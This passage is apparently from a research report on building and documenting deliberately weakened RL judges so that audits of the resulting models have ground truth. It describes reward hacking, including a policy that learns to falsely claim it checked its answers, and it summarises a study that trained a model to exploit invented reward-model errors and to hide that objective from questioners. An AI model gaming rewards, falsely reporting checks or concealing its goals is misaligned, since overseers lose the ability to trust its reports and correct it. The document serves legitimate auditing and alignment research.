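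This tolerance depends on the kind of noise. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. When they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These are single runs, and the judges differ in the number and structure of their errors. The researchers note that their noise experiments don't model persistent blind spots, because they drew new random errors each time a problem came up.

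The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that moderate random noise mostly leaves learning intact and that an overall error rate is not enough to predict the result. Neither shows that a team can ignore a small systematic side effect.

The judge in the first access-control runs misread each of ten features with a probability of 15%, so it misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The harm from this noise looks like an exception because the 15% doesn't measure the same thing as the other percentages.

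### How the profile drifts during training

A frozen judge treats a given text the same way throughout training, apart from the small random changes described earlier. Its error rate on the policy's outputs can still change a great deal because the policy starts to write different things. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with a judge that accepted answers close to the correct one, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one.

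The false acceptance rate at any point in training is

Σ (share of wrong answers in the cell) × (acceptance rate in the cell)

Either factor can change. As calculated earlier, the false acceptance rate in the maths example rises from 6.5% to 50% if the claim spreads from 2% to 60% of wrong answers. The error profile predicts this rise, so it doesn't count against the profile. But if the judge accepts 56% of wrong answers when 60% of them contain the claim, the acceptance rate within at least one cell must have changed. The policy may have found wordings of the claim that the judge accepts 90% of the time, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%.

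*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracks this kind of change in medicine and science, where a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met since the previous check. They classed the judge's decision as wrong if all three models on a reference panel rejected it.

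| Training judge | Medicine: wrong share of new credits | Science: wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the share of wrong credits from 39% to 65% could have happened even if the judge stayed equally accurate on every kind of answer and the policy collected no more wrong credits than before. Suppose the first check finds 61 right credits and 39 wrong ones. If the policy then runs out of criteria it can learn to meet properly, a later check might find 21 right credits and another 39 wrong ones, making the wrong share 65%. In this study the number of wrong credits also grew, so a lack of right ones is probably not the whole explanation.

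The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was similar for both judges. In about 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a match that was too loose. This suggests that a team can often choose cells before training that will remain useful even if the overall error rate rises. However, the panel isn't ground truth, and each configuration had only one training run, although larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine.

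*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared its training judge with a stronger judge every 20 steps. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two curves, but not why one fell while the other rose. The paper acknowledges that a stronger judge whose own errors changed with the policy could also produce this pattern. The study isn't fully independent of the previous one, since both come from Scale AI and share a training judge and a source of criteria.

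### When to repeat the probes

The obvious way to update an error profile is to test the judge on the policy's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, explain how this can go wrong. In one of their experiments, a school maths answer succeeds only if it is correct and puts the result in a box, and the judge is responsible only for the box. They measure how often the judge scores a successful answer above a failed one, with ties counting one half. This measure is

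(1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where *q* is the share of failed answers that already have a box. A_own is the judge's success rate against failures without a box, and A_cross is its success rate against failures with one.

Before training, *q* was 0.16 and the judge scored 0.919. After training, almost every answer had a box, *q* was 0.96 and the judge scored 0.506, about the same as guessing. But the judge could still recognise a missing box almost perfectly, since A_own had only fallen from 0.997 to 0.995. Even a perfect judge of boxes would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52, because it can only guess when both answers have one. In other experiments, retraining a judge on fresh outputs in response to such a drop made it worse at spotting the failures it was responsible for.

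The maths team could have the same problem. If the claim spreads to nearly all wrong answers, the latest outputs will contain too few wrong answers without it to show whether the judge still rejects those. The team should therefore keep its original probes and add fresh outputs to them. Running the original probes at the start and end of training also shows whether the judge itself has changed, which can happen if another company hosts and updates it.

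How often to check fresh outputs depends on how many wrong answers the team needs. If each training step has 32 problems with eight answers each, and half of the answers are wrong, each step gives 128 wrong answers, about four per problem. Near an acceptance rate of 50%, the team needs about 1,070 independent verdicts for a margin of 3 points. But verdicts on the same problem are correlated. At the correlation of 0.53 used earlier, every 2.6 answers carry about as much information as one independent answer, so the team needs about 2,800 wrong answers, or 22 steps. This is close to the intervals of 20 and 25 steps in the two studies of criteria-based judges.

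At each check, the team sorts the wrong answers into cells and compares the judge's actual false acceptance rate with the rate predicted from the original probes. If the two rates differ by more than 3 percentage points, the team looks for the cell responsible and makes new probes from the wordings in that cell. If the difference is only slightly above 3 points, the team collects more data first, because the original rates have margins of error.

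A policy can change substantially within 22 steps, so the team should save every output and regular checkpoints. A frozen judge can score saved outputs as well after training as during it, so the main reason to check during training is to stop a run that has already failed.

### Results that void the planned label

The team plans to label the model variant as one that learned from the weakened judge to falsely claim it has checked its answers. Before training, the claim appears in 2% of wrong answers. The team can decide in advance what each possible result would mean.

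| Wrong answers with the claim after training | Other changes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% in the variant, 3% in the control | None | The label stands |
| 4% in the variant, 3% in the control | None | The policy didn't learn the flaw, so the label is void |
| 60% in the variant, 55% in the control | None | The failure is real, but the weakening didn't cause it |
| 60% in the variant, 3% in the control | Citing a textbook rises from 2% to 30%, in the variant only | The variant has a second failure, so the label is void as a complete description |

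The figures should come from several runs each of the variant and the control, because a difference between the two means little if two control runs differ by as much.

If the team expected 60% but measured 40%, the label may still be valid, because the size of the damage replicated poorly in the access-control experiment. The team can record the measured figure instead of the predicted one.

The claim will probably spread to right answers too, even though the judge in the example gives them no extra reward for it. A policy often can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, so it can't easily limit the claim to the wrong ones. The label should describe the habit as it appears in the model, which may be broader than the flaw in the judge. It shouldn't describe the model as having become worse at maths unless the model's accuracy fell below both its starting value and the control's.

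If the result voids the label, the team can replace it with a description of what the model does instead, but only after confirming that description on new outputs. This is the same reason it retests suspicious cells on new probes. The run still counts as a failed prediction.

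## What record is enough to call the failure ground truth

If the label stands, the maths team can write in its answer key that the model learned to claim it has checked its answers because it was trained on a weakened judge. That is true only if the judge had the flaw, the model has the habit, and the flaw caused the habit. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a model can fail to learn a judge's flaw or can pick up the habit for some other reason.

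### Evidence about the judge, the model and the cause

To support the claim about the judge, the team needs the weakened judge's error rate for each cell, measured on held-out probes, and the unmodified judge's rates on the same probes. The team can't infer these rates from the trained model, because a policy produces only a small range of texts during training and may never trigger some of the judge's errors.

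To support the claim about the model, the record needs the trained model's outputs on new problems, scored by a reference that was not used in the reward. It also needs the starting policy's outputs on the same problems, to show whether the behavior was already there before training.

Establishing what caused the habit requires a control run that differs only in the judge. This shows that the weakening caused the habit, but may not show that the intended flaw did. For example, the first version of the maths judge rejected 12% of right answers without the claim and 4% of those with it, so a policy could have learned to make the claim from this side effect alone. To separate the two causes, the team could run the weakened judge inside a program that uses an answer key to reject every wrong answer with the claim and leaves all other verdicts unchanged. If the claim still spread, the side effect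 would be enough to cause it.

Lyu and colleagues ran a similar test on natural flaws. They repeated four training runs, adding a rule to each that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before, so the blocked pattern had not been responsible. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited. The policy then exploited a different pattern, starting 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

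### Four grounds for a claim about the judge

| Ground | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| True by construction | An overseer that skips good words can never score a clue too high | Bugs, and how often the policy's outputs trigger the flaw |
| Checked on every possible input | A program compares an outdated access policy with the current one on all 124,416 requests | Anything that varies outside those inputs, such as the wording of an explanation |
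| Estimated on held-out probes | The judge accepts 80% of 1,600 wrong answers with the claim | Sampling error, wrong labels, and kinds of answer that nobody included |
| Asserted from the prompt or training data | The team told the judge to trust checked answers | Whether the flaw exists |

The top two grounds are closer in strength than their order suggests. An argument from construction can cover infinitely many inputs, but it describes the code as its author understands it. An exhaustive check runs the actual code, but only on inputs that someone can list, so a team should use both if it can. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote two programs that find the reasons for an access decision by different methods, and the programs agreed on all 124,416 requests. This check doesn't cover the whole judge, because another program identifies the features that a written explanation cites. They used a language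 model to audit that program, and no human audited it.

We may know different parts of a flaw's specification in different ways, so the record should state how each part is known. Wang and colleagues, for example, added a bonus to their judge's scores. Recording that flaw as "known by construction" would be accurate about the bonus's size but misleading about its scope, which depends on the detector.

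If the prompt or training data says a judge has a flaw, that is a reason to expect the flaw, but it should never go into an answer key on that evidence alone. Reading the prompt would not have revealed that the judge described earlier usually kept its verdict when researchers reversed the grading criterion.

### Repair, relabel or discard

The maths team has to decide what to do about its judge's side effect before it can complete a record. When a right answer lacks the claim, the judge is 7 percentage points less likely to accept it than the unmodified judge is. In a training step with 256 answers to hard problems, of which the policy gets 20% right, about 50 right answers lack the claim, so the side effect removes about 3.5 rewards. About 4 wrong answers make the claim, and the intended flaw adds about 3 rewards for them. On easy problems, where 75% of answers are right, the side effect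 removes about 13 rewards per step and the intended flaw adds only 1.

The team could relabel the flaw as "accepts wrong answers with the claim and rejects some right answers without it". That label would be honest, but both errors reward the model for including the claim, so nobody could tell which one had taught it to do so. The team would also have to confirm the new label on new probes.

Repairing the judge is the better choice here because no policy has trained on it yet, the team has a plausible cause, and the repair takes one sentence in the prompt and another round of probes. If a policy had already trained on the faulty judge, relabelling would make more sense, since that policy could still be a useful test case for auditors who only have to find the habit. Discarding the judge makes sense when repairs keep moving the error to other cells or when nobody can explain the side effect.

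### A completed record for the maths judge

Suppose the team weakens the judge by adding "Do not mark an answer down for leaving out a check" to its instructions, then measures the original and weakened judges on new probes. The rates in this table are the main part of the record.

| Answers (1,600 each) | Unmodified judge accepts | Repaired judge accepts (95% interval) | Change in points (90% interval) |
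|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the claim | 95.0% | 95.5% (94.4% to 96.4%) | +0.5 (−0.1 to +1.1) |
| Right, without the claim | 95.0% | 93.5% (92.2% to 94.6%) | −1.5 (−2.3 to −0.7) |
| Wrong, with the claim | 5.0% | 80.0% (78.0% to 81.9%) | +75.0, intended |
| Wrong, without the claim | 5.0% | 5.5% (4.5% to 6.7%) | +0.5 (−0.1 to +1.1) |

Every unintended change is within the 3-point tolerance. The judge is still slightly stricter on right answers without the claim, and the interval excludes zero, so the record lists this as a known side effect even though the judge passes. The remaining entries could look like this:

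| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specification | Accept 80% of wrong answers that claim to have been checked. Keep all other rates within 3 points. Dated 2 March, one week before the first measurement |
| Judges | Same model version, temperature of 0 and code for reading verdicts. The weakened judge's prompt has two extra sentences, quoted in full |
| Probes and labels | Answers by the starting policy, with the claim added or removed by editing, and no problem used twice in a cell. Labels come from the dataset's answer key, and people read all disagreements and a random sample of the rest |
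| Extra cells | Wrong answers that express confidence, cite an authority or are unusually long, 400 of each. All changes are within the tolerance |
| Known side effects | Version 1 accepted 7 points fewer right answers without the claim (4 to 10). Version 2 accepts 1.5 points fewer |
| Exposure | The claim appears in 2% of the starting policy's wrong answers to hard problems, so the judge accepts about 3.3 such answers per step |
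| Control | Three runs on the unmodified judge, with the same starting policy, problems and number of steps as the three variants |
| After training | The claim appears in 57%, 60% and 63% of the variants' wrong answers and in 2%, 3% and 4% of the controls'. It also appears in about half of the variants' right answers. Average accuracy rose from 20% to 27% in the variants and to 33% in the controls |
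| Label | Claims to have checked its answers, whether they are right or wrong |

The label covers right answers because the claim spread to them, and it doesn't mention worse maths because the variants' accuracy rose.

The specification needs a date that others can check, because researchers easily misremember a result as a prediction. Before the run, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote down that a policy would pad its explanations if the judge ignored unnecessary features, but the note had no timestamp, so they call it "predicted" rather than "pre-registered". For their later runs, they committed seven timestamped sets of predictions, and they report amending two of them after seeing some data.

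The entry for the judges has to include the code that reads verdicts. Lyu and colleagues prompted one of their judges to put a 1 or a 0 inside a box, but it wrote its verdict between answer tags. Their code accepts either form. A team that copied the prompt and looked only for the box would have missed this judge's verdicts and measured a different error profile.

The record should also include the accuracy of the tools used to score the trained model. Lyu and colleagues compared their reference program with a blind hand check of 200 responses. The two agreed on 195, and in the other five the program had missed a correct answer that was not in a box. Two people also labelled 150 responses without seeing the results of the programs that detect the 14 patterns, and the programs matched all 150 labels.

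### A hidden objective trained on purpose

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published attempt to establish an answer key for an audit, though it didn't involve weakening a real judge. It gave a version of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku an objective it calls reward-model sycophancy, which is to do whatever the model believes reward models score highly, even when it knows that users would not want this.

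The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Another model wrote 522,670 documents that present these errors as the findings of a study at Oxford, and the researchers trained Haiku on them. On a multiple-choice test about the errors, Haiku then gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, up from 42%.

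Knowing about the errors hardly changed how the model behaved, so the researchers taught it to exploit 47 of them. They fine-tuned it on about 74,000 answers, many of which exploited at least one error, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the 47 errors. They held out the other five errors and removed any fine-tuning example to which one of them could have applied. They also trained the model to hide its objective when questioned.

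If the model had exploited only the 47 errors it was trained on, it might have learned just 47 separate habits. The held-out errors tested whether it had learned something more general.

| Stage | Exploits the trained errors | Exploits the held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 33% | 34% |

The percentages are shares of the answers in which an error could have applied, as classified by another language model. The model exploited the held-out errors about as often as the trained ones, although no training example had shown it how to exploit them. A count of behaviours is incomplete without these rates, because even after fine-tuning the model exploited an error in only about a third of the answers where it could have, and the original model already put chocolate in some recipes.

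In a second test, the model read several news articles, one of which described a newly invented reward-model error, and then answered a question about a different article. The researchers compared how often the answer exploited the error with how often it did so when the articles attributed such preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. The difference was near zero in the original model and grew during training, so general suggestibility is an unlikely explanation.

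The researchers also repeated the training without the documents, and the resulting models exploited held-out and new errors much less. The documents therefore caused much of the behaviour's spread beyond the 47 trained errors. Two other ways of choosing the held-out errors gave similar results.

### What the blind teams found

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. To succeed, they had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and name more than 90% of the 52 errors. The strange verses came from one of the held-out errors. The organisers had checked beforehand that the model could list all 52 when asked directly about the Oxford study, so the errors were there to find.

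| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Succeeded | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send prompts to the model | Failed | More than 70 |

Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The hours are how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the invented errors. All three successful teams discovered this by finding some of the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search for text with a similar meaning could also have found the documents. With only four teams of different sizes, the results are weak evidence about which auditing method is best. They do suggest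 that an audit is much easier when documents in the training data describe the cause of a failure, which would not be the case for a habit learned from a weakened judge.

The teams also found side effects of the training. Two teams spent time on the model's belief that the year was 2025, which came from the dates in the invented documents. One team found and used leftover tags from a hidden scratchpad, which the researchers had failed to remove from 44 of roughly 70,000 examples. Another searched the data for "Carlos Mendoza", a fictional person in one of the training samples, and found an invented document about a different Carlos Mendoza. The researchers attributed this to their models' tendency to reuse certain names. These are real properties of the model or its data, but they are unrelated to the objective. With a record of known side effects, a grader would know how to treat such findings,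 and later researchers could more easily see when an auditing tool had succeeded only by detecting them.

### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. For each prompt, they paired the answers that exploited the most errors with those that exploited the fewest.

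The replication tested five trained and five held-out errors, with 100 prompts for each. Training made the model exploit both groups more. Fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone generalized less well to the held-out errors, so the training method affected whether the model acquired a general objective. The replication provides less evidence on trained errors than the original, because its main test covers only 5 of the 46. The original had 47, and the missing one is probably the instruction to hide the objective, which the replication taught in a separate stage.

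The two models also differ in how well the objective is hidden. In the original, asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed information about the errors in 11.4% of samples. In the replication, the rate was close to zero. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game, so nobody knows whether human teams would find their model's objective. Two models with the same item in the answer key can therefore be very different tests, so a record has to describe the particular model as well as the training recipe.

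### Does behaviour matter more than the judge's profile?

One could conclude from these studies that the judge's error profile hardly matters. The errors were fictional until the researchers built a reward to match them, and the evidence that convinced other people came from the trained model, which is also what an auditor examines. If the answer key records only that a model claims to have checked its answers, measurements of the model can establish this regardless of what the judge was like.

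This is right about the claim that the model has the habit, but not about the other claims. The teams in the auditing game had to find a root cause, which behaviour on the trained errors couldn't establish. Marks and colleagues needed held-out errors, newly invented errors and a run without the documents to show that one objective caused the separate behaviours. If auditors of the maths model have to explain why it makes the claim, the answer key needs the same kind of support, including the judge's profile.

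The team can also use the profile to decide where to look for failures it did not intend, since a behavioural test finds only the failures it was designed to detect. If the profile shows that the judge is lenient towards answers that cite a textbook, the team knows to count textbook citations in the trained model's answers. Without the profile, the team might mark an auditor's correct report of this habit as wrong.

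Later users of a model also depend on the list of its faults. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's word predictions with those of the model it came from. On models with injected biases, the paper reports that a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the model shows each bias. If the model had learned only half of them, a third of the full list would be two thirds of the biases actually present.

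If the model's behaviour after training doesn't match the label, the label is invalid, however good the judge's profile is. Even if the behaviour matches, the judge's profile is needed when the label names a cause or is meant to be complete.

### What the main studies documented

| Study | Ground for the judge's flaw | Evidence that the model learned it | Evidence about the cause | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
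| Lyu and colleagues | Mostly natural flaws, measured on 471 problems | Count of wrong answers with the pattern that the judge accepted | Unseeded runs, runs on other judges, and runs with a pattern blocked | One small policy and 14 known patterns |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Construction, probes and some exhaustive checks | Exact score for every output | Runs on the exact judge | Only one run for several judges, and no explanation for the varying size of the damage |
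| Wang and colleagues | Construction for the size of the bonus, a detector for its scope | Bonus and clean score logged separately | Run without the bonus | No error rates for the detector |
| CodeNames overseers | Construction | Computed true score | Run on the robust overseer | One run per overseer |
| Marks and colleagues | Simulated reward model with 47 invented errors | Held-out errors and newly invented ones | Runs without the documents | No real judge, and training data that states the errors outright |
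| Sheshadri and colleagues | Classifier that counts exploited errors | Five trained and five held-out errors | Tests after each training stage | No blind audit, and few of the trained errors tested |

Most of these gaps follow from each study's goals. Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict exploitation of flaws that judges already have, so they had no reason to specify a deliberate one. A team that needs ground truth can borrow the dated predictions and blocked patterns from Lyu and colleagues, the exact controls from Arunkumar and colleagues, and the held-out behaviours from the auditing game.

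The maths team could adapt the held-out behaviours without much work by removing every geometry problem from training, then counting how often the claim appears in the model's geometry answers. If it appears there as often as in other subjects, the label can describe a general habit. Otherwise, the label should specify the subjects where the habit appears.

### Keeping auditors blind

A complete record reveals the answer, so publishing it too early ruins the audit. The organisers of the auditing game kept the people who trained the model behind a strict information barrier. A researcher in New York still found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of his teammates in California were awake. The organisers had to improvise, splitting the team in two so that those who had not seen the solution could continue.

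Keeping auditors blind can also mean giving them inaccurate information. The organisers told the auditors that the model had gone through pretraining, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. They admit this was slightly misleading, because the model was trained on the invented documents after its ordinary fine-tuning. The record should therefore include what the auditors were told and which data they received.

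The maths team can keep its record secret during the audit and still prove that it wrote the record beforehand. It first publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. After the audit, it releases the file so that anyone can check that the hash matches. If the team hashes only a short text, such as the label, it should first add a long random string so that an auditor can't find the label by hashing likely guesses.

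Once a record is public, the model is less useful for blind tests, because an automated auditor may have been trained on the record. The replication's public release of its model and data helps others check the work easily, but it also makes this problem more likely. A team with several model variants can publish some in full and keep the rest private, along with their records, for later audits.

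### Cost and a possible standard

Measuring the judge takes little compute compared with training. The audits by Lyu and colleagues took about 12 of the project's 242 GPU-hours and spared them at least one pointless experiment. A newer 27-billion-parameter judge accepted "Thought process:" on only 1.5% of the problems and almost nothing else on their list. Exposure would have stayed below 0.17 accepted answers per step, so they didn't train against it. For the maths judge, 6,400 probes need 19,200 verdicts if the unmodified judge runs twice, the same number that 75 training steps need.

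The control runs cost far more than the probes, since adding three controls to three variants doubles the cost. A team that can't afford the controls can label only what the model does, without naming the cause, and still use the model to test whether an auditor finds the habit. Running fewer probes is a worse way to save money, because it saves little and leaves side effects undetected.

The closest thing to a published standard is the reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose in their survey. It asks researchers to report:

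- the judge's version and the settings of the code that extracts answers
- error rates with intervals, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training
- the share of invalid replies and the results of adversarial probes
- a trusted reference score beside the training reward, and the variation between runs
- results for more than one family of models
- the released verdicts and code

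Gupta and Joshi wrote the protocol for reinforcement learning with automatic rewards in general. It doesn't include a dated statement of an intended flaw, a paired comparison with the unmodified judge, a tolerance for side effects or an estimate of exposure. It also allows researchers to replace the two error rates with a single number, 1 minus their sum. Like selection error, this number doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a team with a deliberately weakened judge should always report both rates.

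We found no standard written specifically for deliberately weakened judges, although one may exist. Until one is in use, a team can follow Gupta and Joshi's protocol and add the items it lacks from the maths team's record.
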